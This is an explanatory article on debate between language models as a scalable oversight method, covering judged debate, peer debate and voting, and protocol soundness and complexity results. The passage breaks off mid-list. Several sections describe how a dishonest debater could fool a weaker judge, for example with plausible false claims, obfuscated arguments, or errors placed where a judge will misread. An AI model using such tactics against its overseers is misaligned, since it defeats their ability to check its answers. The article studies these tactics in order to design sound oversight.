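# Debate between language models as a verifiable oversight method

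## What debate between language models is, and what it would mean to verify by it

Debate between language models is a family of procedures in which two or more models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to answer questions in writing) argue over an answer. The exchange is meant to expose errors that a single model, or a person reading its answer, would miss. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Since 2023, other researchers have used the same name for a different procedure, mostly to get better answers.

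Long documents show the supervision problem most clearly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage has to be right, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, and only human judgement settles what counts as right. Yet no developer can pay experts to read a whole contract for each training example. Asking the model to explain itself is of limited help, because reading an argument that you could not have produced does not by itself tell you whether to accept its claim, as *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out.

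*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and can only judge the result of others, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw so subtle that a person needs someone to point it out, even after the answer has been explained. Scalable oversight is the supervision of a more capable AI system by a weaker overseer. It is most needed where no answer key exists, since a developer who had one would train on it (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*).

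### Two procedures under one name

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two debaters argue before a separate judge, who is usually weaker than they are. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays only to win.

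Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. A model plays the game against a copy of itself many times, and training reinforces whatever wins. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty is the best strategy and training should lead the model to it. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

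*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses peer debate to get more accurate answers from existing models without further training. Several copies of a model first answer a question independently. The experimenters then paste the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt, ask for an updated response, and repeat. The copies settle on an answer by vote or consensus, with no separate judge, and none gains by beating another.

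The literature does not distinguish very well between debate before a judge and discussion that ends in a vote. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies of debate among AI agents and found no widely accepted definition. The agents usually settle by voting, but some versions include a judge who manages the exchange. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) does separate debate before a judge from round-robin discussion that ends in a majority vote.

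In one of Du and colleagues' transcripts, two agents are asked how many gems are in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. In the first round, one agent sets up the algebra wrongly, tries out values for the number of rubies, and settles on 225, while the other gets 595. Each then reads both solutions. The first agent now accepts that there are 140 rubies, but it subtracts 35 again when it counts the emeralds, gets 245 of them, and arrives at a total of 560. The second agent stays at 595. In the last round both answer 595. The first agent's final message says only that it agrees with the other solution and doesn't correct the extra subtraction, so a reader can't tell from it whether the agent found its mistake or just deferred to the other agent.

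Now suppose the same question goes to a judged debate (this version is invented). One debater answers 560 and shows its working, and its opponent answers 595. The opponent challenges only one line of that working, 2 × 140 − 35 = 245, and quotes the sentence in the puzzle that sets the number of emeralds at twice the number of rubies. Even if the first debater still insists that the 35 applies to the emeralds too, the judge can decide for 595 by comparing that one sentence with that one line of arithmetic.

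Irving and colleagues illustrate the opponent's role with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who heard only the opening answers would have chosen Bali because it sounds warmer, without thinking of the passport. If the debate had ended with Alice's objection, the judge would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster service. So the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

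### Who does what, and what to compare it with

Many recent experiments give the two debaters different jobs. The proposer offers an answer, and the critic assesses or attacks it. A judge, either a human or a weaker model, decides the debate. Experiments differ in how freely debaters can choose their positions. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer if it finds the answer correct. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters and assigned one the right answer and the other a wrong one.

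An experimenter can test whether the opponent helps by removing it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to do this. In consultancy, one expert argues for an answer before the judge, and nobody opposes it. In their version, the consultant had a 50 per cent chance of having to defend the wrong answer. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could read as much argument per round as in a debate. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of having an opposing expert. They modelled consultancy on a bad case of training from human ratings, in which the raters cannot distinguish true answers from answers that merely sound true.

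A debate can beat this kind of consultancy fairly easily because half the consultants argue for something false. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call it a weak baseline for this reason. A fairer variant is open consultancy, where the consultant picks the answer it will defend. Elasky and colleagues use it as their main baseline, so that a gap between debate and consultancy measures what the critic adds and not the effect of forcing consultants to lie.

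The other comparison condition is direct answering, in which the judge answers the question with no help. It tests whether the stronger models' help improves the judge's answers at all. Debate can beat consultancy without beating direct answering, since a critic may only undo the damage done by a misleading consultant. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results came close to this pattern on tasks where judge and debaters saw the same material. Where the debaters have read a text that the judge has not, direct answering is little better than guessing, and debate may beat it only because the debaters' quotations have passed some of the text to the judge. For such tasks, Kenton and colleagues add a version in which the judge answers with the whole text at hand.

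### Three things "verifiable" can mean

Experiments of this sort measure how often judges are right. This is the weakest of the things people may mean when they say that debate makes a model's answers verifiable. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90 per cent on algebra tests, but that score is an average over many questions and does not guarantee that any single answer is correct.

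In a stronger sense, verifying by debate means that the rules of the procedure guarantee, under stated assumptions, that false claims lose. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example that uses one model and a human checker instead of two debaters. A model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks one of its requirements, picked at random, against fixed records. If the schedule has 50 requirements and at least one fails, the check exposes the problem with a probability of at least 1 in 50, whatever the model writes in its defence. This guarantee is weak, and the organiser would want many more checks, but it holds for every false claim of this kind and follows from the structure of the task, so it doesn't require a track record.

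The remaining meaning is that the process leaves something a third party can recheck with the same result. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes programs that do this. A certifying algorithm returns each output with a certificate, or witness, that the output is correct, and the user checks it. For example, a program that outputs "composite" for 91 can also print 7 × 13 as the certificate. Anyone can multiply the two numbers, today or in ten years, without having to trust the program.

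The rules can provide a guarantee without producing a record that others can recheck. The organiser is confident because they picked the requirement at random, but someone who later reads in a log that requirement 17 passed has to take the organiser's word that the choice was random. Under the 2018 plan, an answer may have no record at all, because Irving and colleagues consider it enough for the trained model to state its answer without a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still run the debate when the model is in use, without human judges, and trust the proposer's output as long as the critic points out no flaw.

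Debate can also improve accuracy without having either of the stronger properties, as an invented case shows. An insurer asks a model whether each of 100 losses falls under a policy that covers only sudden damage. A weaker judge gets 70 right alone and 88 right after listening to two debaters. All 12 remaining errors concern leaks that went on for months. Each time, the proposer describes the leak as sudden, at length and in vivid detail, the critic correctly objects that it was slow, and the judge sides with the longer account. For claims of this kind, the risk of a wrong verdict is 100 per cent even with an honest critic, so the rules of the debate guarantee nothing. An auditor cannot settle the matter from the transcript either, because it contains two descriptions of the leak and no date or photograph that every reader would have to interpret the same way. A second judge who reads it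 reaches the opposite verdict.

Somebody who knows only that a case comes from the same set can still reasonably be 88 per cent confident in the verdict. That figure stops applying once they learn that the case involves a slow leak, or once training has taught the proposer which false claims this judge will accept.

### Completeness, protocol soundness and sound arguments

Guarantees for debate use terms from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier. A protocol has completeness if an honest debater defending a true claim wins with high probability, whatever the opponent does. It has protocol soundness if the judge rejects a false claim with high probability whenever the debater opposing it plays honestly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the judge to accept a true claim with probability at least *c* and a false one with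 probability at most *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between the two probabilities. Their definition also limits the honest debater's computing time but not the dishonest one's, which in effect requires that telling the truth be easier than lying.

A protocol must both reject false claims and accept true ones, because a judge could do either alone by giving every claim the same verdict. With human checkers, these two goals conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, each further check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the model may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. If each round has a 95 per cent chance of going right, we can be only about 60 per cent sure that a true claim will survive ten rounds.

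The soundness of a debate protocol rests on a strong assumption, that the opponent plays honestly, whereas the verifier in a single-prover proof must catch false claims unaided. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two models of equal ability, the right incentives for both, and one of the two telling the truth, which may not be realistic. Irving and colleagues argue that training should produce the honest opponent, since whoever exposes a lie wins, and that two copies of one model are equally able. But copies are also likely to share blind spots, and the definition of soundness gives no guarantee against a false claim that neither debater recognises as false. Kenton and colleagues also noted in 2024 that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters' training has converged.

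Logicians use "sound" differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "There are 140 rubies and twice as many emeralds, so there are 280 emeralds" is a sound argument about the treasure chest. The argument for 245 emeralds is unsound because it starts from a false premise about the 35.

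Soundness in this sense is a property of a single argument, while protocol soundness depends on the rules and the judge together, and covers all false claims and everything a dishonest debater might try. A sound protocol can still produce transcripts full of unsound arguments, because a sound argument always has a true conclusion, so any argument for a false claim must be unsound. A debater can also present a sound argument and lose, if the judge finds the reply easier to believe.

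A judge who could always tell whether an argument was sound, and who accepted claims only on sound arguments, would never accept a false claim, even without a critic. Actual judges, human or model, have to rely largely on plausibility, which is how believable a statement or argument seems to a reader, whether or not it is sound. The proposer's account of the slow leak was plausible, and so was the line that gave 245 emeralds, at least to a reader who did not reread the puzzle.

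## Peer debate: agents that read each other's answers and vote

Peer debate has no judge, so the agents that write the answers also assess them. Du and colleagues ran most of their 2023 experiments with three copies of a ChatGPT model and two rounds of debate. Prompts that made the agents less likely to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers. The agents otherwise tended to agree with each other, which Du and colleagues thought might come from training models to follow instructions and please human raters.

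Du and colleagues tested debate on arithmetic with six two-digit numbers, where a single agent got 67.0 per cent right, a majority vote among several agents 69.0, and debate 81.8. On grade-school word problems, the scores were 77.0, 81.0 and 85.0, though the gap between voting and debate is about the size of the standard error. They also found cases where every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still finished with the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not do. Their tests of factual knowledge did not include a majority vote. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy rose from 63.9 per cent for one agent to 71.1 for debate, but we can't tell how much of that gain came from the debate and how much from having several agents.

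### What a vote achieves without any talk

To separate the two, an experimenter can take a majority vote over the agents' first answers, before they have read anything. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

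Voting alone therefore raises accuracy from 60 to 68.3 per cent. But it lowers accuracy when the agents are usually wrong. If each agent is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 31.7 per cent of the time.

With more than two options, agents can be wrong more often than not and still gain from voting, as long as their errors are spread across different wrong answers. If each agent picks the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each of three wrong answers 20 per cent of the time, the most common answer among five agents is right about 51 per cent of the time, with ties broken at random. More generally, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that the vote's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of independent agents grows, provided that each agent is more likely to pick the right answer than any other single answer.

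Copies of one model do not make independent errors. Suppose that five agents all give the same answer on half the questions and answer independently on the other half. The majority is then right 64.1 per cent of the time, halfway between the 60 per cent for one agent and the 68.3 per cent for five independent agents. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express the effect of correlation as an effective number of voters, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers. In this example ρ is 0.5, so five agents count as 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand would count as about two.

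Using different models does not remove the problem, because they learn from similar text. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026), three different models debated on six benchmarks, and when they split, the minority was right in roughly one case in four. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models marked answers right or wrong. The best three-member panel scored only 89.61 per cent, against 89.55 for the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes. No panel that deliberated beat its strongest member.

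### A model in which talk changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues asked what debate adds to the vote. They represent an agent's belief as a list of positive numbers that work like counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a 3 for the right answer and a 2 for the wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. The agent draws a set of probabilities from this distribution and uses them to draw its answer. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for each neighbour that gave it, including itself as a neighbour.

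Take five agents that all start with counts of 3 and 2 and all read one another. If four of the five opening answers are right, every agent's counts become 7 and 3, and its belief in the right answer goes from 60 to 70 per cent. If only two are right, the counts become 5 and 5 and the belief drops to 50. On average three are right, which gives 6 and 4, or 60 per cent again. Write *S* for the total of an agent's counts, *p* for its belief in the right answer and *n* for the number of answers it reads. Then

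expected new belief = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p

Choi and colleagues prove that in their model an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. Some debates correct a wrong answer and others replace a right answer with a wrong one, and on average these effects cancel.

The term *np* in the numerator depends on the symmetry assumption that an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another satisfy this, but an expert among novices does not. The expert's belief would tend to fall towards the novices', and theirs would tend to rise. For mixed groups, Choi and colleagues prove that a measure of the whole group's belief still stays constant on average.

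The accuracy of the vote can change even when the belief stays constant. In the five-agent example, the majority is right 68.3 per cent of the time before any discussion and 66.7 per cent of the time after one round. After that round, all five agents hold the same revised belief, which depends on the opening answers they happened to give, so the second figure is an average over all possible sets of opening answers. Because the agents have all read the same five answers, their new answers are correlated, and the vote cancels less of the chance error.

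The agents in this model count answers without reading the arguments behind them, so a flawless derivation has as much influence as a guess. It isn't surprising, then, that they do no better than a simple vote count. The theorem matters for language models only to the extent that they behave the same way.

### Debate against voting in experiments

Choi and colleagues tested this with five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, average accuracy was 72.1 per cent for a single agent, 73.8 for the best form of debate and 76.9 for the vote. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4. The average accuracy of the individual agents hardly changed between rounds, which fits the theorem.

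The results vary a good deal between tasks, which the averages don't show. On arithmetic, the Qwen agents' vote was right 99 per cent of the time, but when every agent read every other's answers, accuracy was 76 per cent after two rounds of debate and 67 per cent after five. On the other six benchmarks combined, two rounds of this debate did about as well as the vote, so arithmetic accounts for the whole average gap. The Llama agents did worse with debate on five of the seven benchmarks. Du and colleagues had found a large advantage for debate on arithmetic, so the effect of debate varies with the model and the set-up even within one kind of task.

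A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored nearly the same on grade-school mathematics by voting (94.3 per cent) as in the best debate (94.0 per cent). Assigning roles helped in one case, on questions of professional medicine, where agents prompted to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer reached 84.2 per cent by debating and 82.4 per cent by voting. On grade-school mathematics, agents with assigned roles did better by voting.

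Choi and colleagues also ran a version that used the answer key to freeze an agent's answer for the rest of the debate once it was right. On formal logic, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50.0 to 68.3 per cent. This suggests that agents often reach the right answer and then abandon it, but part of the gain is artificial, because freezing right answers would also raise the score of an agent that guessed afresh each round. Two practical versions used the previous round's majority instead of the answer key. Both averaged about 76 per cent after two rounds, which is better than ordinary debate but no better than a vote taken before any debate.

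### When the agents are not alike

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts from different assumptions and proves that debate beats the opening vote. In its model, an agent's response depends on how it interprets the question, and the other agents' responses are evidence about the right interpretation. The proof assumes that, for every agent, the question fits the right interpretation better than any wrong one, and that the agents' responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. It also assumes that at least one opening response points to the right interpretation more strongly than to any other. Agents who give such a response can then persuade the others, even if they are in the minority.

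These are demanding conditions for copies of one model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that independence may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases. Their results, with seven agents and up to ten rounds, are mixed. On LLMBar, a test of how well models assess other models' answers, debate beat voting for all four models they tried, raising Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 77.8 to 81.8 per cent. On the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench, however, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.8 per cent by voting and 74.0 by debating. After two rounds of debate, the seven agents tended to be either all right or all wrong.

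The two theorems do not contradict each other. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that debate is neutral among similar agents but can correct errors when one agent has something the others lack. They try to hold debates only in the second situation. In their system, a leader answers alone, and the process ends there if it assigned high probability to the words of its answer. Otherwise it hears from one other agent at a time, starting with a challenger, until it is confident. The probabilities are a useful signal of accuracy. The leader was right 85.5 per cent of the time when even the least likely word-piece in its answer had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9 per cent of the time when that probability was below 0.50.

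In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change both the opening answers and how agents weigh them. They sample ten answers and begin the debate with a varied set of five. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct opening answer from 79 to 91 per cent. They also train the agents to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10 and to use the others' ratings. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, and agents weight them accordingly, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round.

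Choosing opening answers for their differences has a drawback, because it discards information about how often each answer came up. On the full MMLU, Qwen's debates from varied opening answers scored 74.3 per cent without the confidence training, compared with 76.4 per cent for a plain vote. Zhu and colleagues found only a very weak correlation between the variety of the opening answers and the gain from debate, 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

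Liu and colleagues add a term to Choi's model for private critique, meaning whatever an agent concludes from examining the solutions beyond counting them. If the critique favours the right answer more than the agent's current belief does, the agent tends to become more confident in that answer. To train a model to critique solutions, they had it solve a mathematics problem several times, showed it one solution for each of its two most common answers, and rewarded it if its final answer was right. The theory also implies that the guaranteed gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, while the agents' answers become more alike. On three of the four benchmarks, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fell.

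The table gives accuracy in per cent. MATH-500 consists of mathematics problems, GSM8K of grade-school word problems and GPQA of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Vote | Ordinary debate | Modified debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoa and colleagues: MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.4 | 74.8 | 87.2 (debate only when unsure) |
| Zhu and colleagues: GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 90.8 | 84.7 | 93.2 (varied openings, trained confidence) |
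| Zhu and colleagues: GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5 | 33.9 | 36.1 (varied openings, trained confidence) |
| Liu and colleagues: four mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 61.6 (trained critique) |

Yoa and colleagues report beating voting on MATH-500 by four problems out of 500. The reduction in tokens (word-pieces) is more impressive, with about 1,100 per question compared with 5,200 for a vote among seven samples and 11,800 for ordinary debate. In the last row, part of the gain comes from the training itself, which also raised the model's accuracy with voting to 56.7 per cent. Debate added the remaining 4.9 points, whereas before the training it had lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The same trained model averaged 65.0 per cent with voting alone when Liu and colleagues let it answer each problem up to 32 times.

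Both kinds of training need an answer key. An overseer without one would have to hope that calibrated confidence and good critique carry over from questions people can already mark. Zhu and colleagues did find gains on two benchmarks held out of training, but these were also multiple-choice exams with known answers.

Confidence may also be a poorer guide to errors for a critic than for the agent that builds the answer. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied a rubric-scoring task in which a Constructor wrote the reasoning and an Auditor checked it. They tested whether the probabilities a model assigned to its own words could identify reasoning that a separate judge model had marked as a critical failure. Given one failure and one sound piece of reasoning, this measure would rank them correctly about 80 per cent of the time for the Constructor and 63 per cent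 for the Auditor, where guessing gives 50.

### What changes when agents read one another

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' answers may have found a mistake, deferred to the group, or answered differently just because it was asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tried to tell these apart with GPT-4o. Some agents reconsidered alone, others saw only which answers their peers had chosen, and a third group also saw their peers' full reasoning. Seeing only the answers raised the rate of changed answers by about 7 to 10 percentage points over reconsidering alone, and seeing the reasoning as well added only about 4 more.

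On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, agents changed 2,436 answers after seeing their peers' choices. In 55.1 per cent of these cases, the agent also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues count a change as strict conformity only if the agent kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it, and 39.4 per cent of the changes met this definition. By this measure, most of the changes were not due to social pressure, and they cannot be put down to persuasion either, because the agents had seen no arguments.

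*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) studied newer models (GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling) on 50 survey questions about political and social views, which have no right answer. Before each turn, Qian told the agents to be friendly or hostile, or gave no instruction about tone. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement with their peers in 71 to 96 per cent of replies, depending on the group, compared with 10 to 19 per cent for agents told to be hostile. In every group, agents' first and last answers to the survey questions were the same in more than 92 per cent of cases.

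Instructing one agent to disagree had little effect on how often the other changed its answer. When Qian privately told one agent to oppose the other's central conclusion, the other disagreed in return far more often, but it changed its choice in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent without the instruction. In one exchange that changed an answer, an agent pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which its peer had not considered. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools, because agents with the same prompt and similar knowledge seldom have anything new to tell each other.

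Agents changed their answers readily in the first of these studies and almost never in the second. The studies used different models and questions, so neither rate necessarily holds for peer debate in general. In both, the transcript is poor evidence of why an agent holds its final answer. Some of the GPT-4o agents changed their answers without having seen a reason to, and Qian's agents expressed agreement or disagreement largely according to the tone they had been told to adopt.

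### What agreement is worth to an overseer

How much an overseer should trust a unanimous answer from five agents depends on how independent the agents are. Suppose each agent is right 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If the agents are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.6⁵ and the chance that all five are wrong is 0.4⁵, so a unanimous answer is right 88 per cent of the time. If they in effect share one answer on half the questions, as in the earlier example, a unanimous answer is right only 62 per cent of the time, barely more often than a single agent's answer.

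Agreement after a debate can be even weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose that debate always brings the five agents to a single answer but leaves each agent's average accuracy at 60 per cent, as in Choi's model. The agents are then unanimous on every question and right on 60 per cent of them. The overseer also cannot tell from a transcript how correlated the agents' errors are. Measuring the correlation requires questions with known answers, and the estimate may not hold for questions that nobody can mark.

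Disagreement is more useful because it shows where someone should look. A small classifier was trained on debate logs to decide when to overturn the majority, and about 81 per cent of its reversals were correct. This improves average accuracy but gives the overseer no reason to accept any particular reversal.

To check a unanimous answer, the overseer would have to solve the problem or read a complete solution, which is the work that debate was supposed to avoid. Peer debate doesn't reduce that work. Agents gain nothing by exposing each other's mistakes, so they have no incentive to narrow a long solution down to one disputed line that a weaker reader could check. They can also drop an error without identifying it, as one agent did in the treasure-chest example.

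## How a judged debate reduces a large claim to one small check

A critic in a judged debate has an incentive to find the proposer's mistake, because it wins by exposing it. It can also narrow a dispute about a large claim to one small check. Suppose a proposer states the total of 1,024 numbers, a critic disputes it, and the judge is willing to look up only one of the numbers. The proposer gives the totals of the first 512 numbers and the last 512, and the judge checks that they add up to the claimed total. The critic picks the half whose total it disputes, and the proposer splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds, a single number is left, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The judge looks it up in the list, and the proposer wins if it matches the value the proposer gave.

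If the true total is 51,300 and the proposer claims 51,306, at least one of two half-totals that add up to 51,306 must be wrong. The proposer can put the extra 6 in either half or spread it over both, but if the critic keeps picking a wrong half, the proposer ends up misstating a single number that the judge can look up. If the claimed total is right, an honest proposer wins whichever halves the critic picks. The judge does ten additions and one look-up, whereas adding up the list would take 1,023 additions. A list of about a million numbers would need only ten more rounds.

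This works only if the critic can find the wrong half. If it picks a half whose total is right, the proposer can tell the truth from then on and still win, even though the overall total is false. In this example, the critic can find the wrong half by adding up the list itself. Each claim must also be definitely true or false. If one entry read "a few dozen", two people could disagree about a half-total without either being wrong.

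Finally, the judge has to read the last number correctly. A dishonest proposer chooses where to put its error, so it will look for an entry the judge is likely to misread, such as a 1 that looks like a 7. A judge who would read 1,023 of the 1,024 entries correctly could still accept the wrong total.

### What more turns add

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. The proposer states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers. After 100 halvings, the judge only has to check whether one number is prime, which a computer can do quickly. Their main theorem extends this to a very large class of problems, which they describe using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require.

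An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm can answer alone. NP contains those where it can confirm a "yes" if given a suitable hint. For example, finding a route through 100 cities that is shorter than 5,000 kilometres may be very hard, but anyone can add up the length of a proposed route. PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limited number of turns. A program can try every line of play and reuse the same memory each time, though it may need an exponential number of steps.

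Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and give the debaters unlimited computing power. Which problems the judge can decide then depends on how many statements the debaters make.

| Statements | Question the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does the claim pass the judge's own test? | P |
| One | Is there a statement that convinces the judge? | NP |
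| Two | Is there a statement that convinces the judge whatever the reply? | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number *n* | The same, with *n* alternating statements | ΣₙP |
| Polynomially many | The same, with the number growing with the question | PSPACE |

The second statement already lets a judge who can only compare two holiday destinations find the best of thousands. The critic wins if it can name a better destination than the proposer did, so the proposer's only safe choice is the best one.

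The theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer. The proof uses a textbook result to rewrite any PSPACE problem as a chain of the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move such that...", ending in a condition that is quick to check. Such a chain describes a debate. In the halving game, for example, the proposer states what is in memory halfway through a computation of 2ⁿ steps, and the critic picks the half that contains an error. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after *n* rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge carries out.

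Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. But the results give them hope that a judge's weakness need not limit what people can supervise.

### An experiment with six pixels

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, six in all. They couldn't lie about a pixel's value, but they could choose pixels that might mislead the judge. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from six random pixels. It decided which of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

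With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In six-pixel debates, the honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the images, even though an image counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. The debate results depended on making the liar name its digit in advance. When it could change its answer as pixels were revealed, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

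A search program with full access to the judge, rather than a trained model, chose the debaters' moves, trying out 10,000 continuations for each. The comparison with random pixels also doesn't show how much the opponent contributed, because a single helper who picked informative pixels might do much better than chance too. The lies that succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater could not refute an 8 by showing a blank spot where the 8 would have a stroke.

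The six pixels in this game are each weak evidence, so the game does not really reduce a claim to one decisive check. A game that Irving and colleagues built for people comes closer. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge in the whole debate. Alice can say that a certain spot is the cat's green eye without revealing anything. If Bob knows that the spot isn't green, he can reveal that pixel and win, so by leaving it hidden he in effect admits that she is right about the colour. Irving and colleagues played this game only informally, and they found it extremely difficult to lie.

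### Debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE theorem assumes that debaters can play optimally, which is unrealistic for long computations. If a computation has 2¹⁰⁰ steps, an honest proposer has to know what is in memory after 2⁹⁹ of them, and the critic needs the same knowledge to notice a false statement. No computer could run that many steps. Limited computing power may also favour the liar, who can sometimes produce, with little computation, an obfuscated argument whose flaw an honest opponent would need exponential time to find.

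Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed part of this problem in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, not much more than it takes to do the task once, and the judge needs far less. The honest debater still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In the simplest protocol, the proposer does the whole task and writes down every step. The critic names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step against the earlier lines it depends on. To add up the 1,024 numbers, the proposer would write down 1,024 running totals. If the critic names line 612, the judge checks that the total in line 611 plus the 612th number equals the total in line 612. This takes one move instead of ten rounds, and it works because the proposer commits to every line before the critic chooses one. The protocol belongs to a family that Brown-Cohen and colleagues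 call debate with cross-examination, in which the participants can also question separate copies of a debater. With language models, this can mean asking the same model again with the earlier messages removed from its prompt, so that its answer can't depend on them.

The theory models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers short questions. For a legal contract, one question might be whether two clauses contradict each other. The debaters predict from their training how people would answer, while the judge asks real people only about the disputed step. The number of human answers needed therefore doesn't grow with the length of the contract.

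In return, the method covers fewer tasks. It works only for arguments that people could check in full, step by step, if they had enough time, and many computations in PSPACE have no step-by-step record of manageable length. The debaters must also predict human answers very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may be too much to assume.

### When people disagree about a step

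The protocol so far assumes that people always answer a question the same way. Irving and colleagues had already noticed in 2018 that the halving game fails when steps involve chance. A dishonest proposer could claim that a fair coin landed heads 20 times in a row. No single toss looks suspicious, even though the chance of the whole run is only about one in a million.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main protocol deals with this by preventing either debater from choosing how the chance events turn out. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate it in a convenient form. The task is a written procedure with *T* steps, each of which records a yes or a no. Some steps follow mechanically from earlier ones, and others ask a question on which people differ. The proposer claims that the procedure ends in "yes" with a probability of at least 2/3. The theorem deals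 only with cases in which this is true or the probability is below 1/3. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The proposer states the probability that the answer is yes, given the earlier answers that the step depends on.
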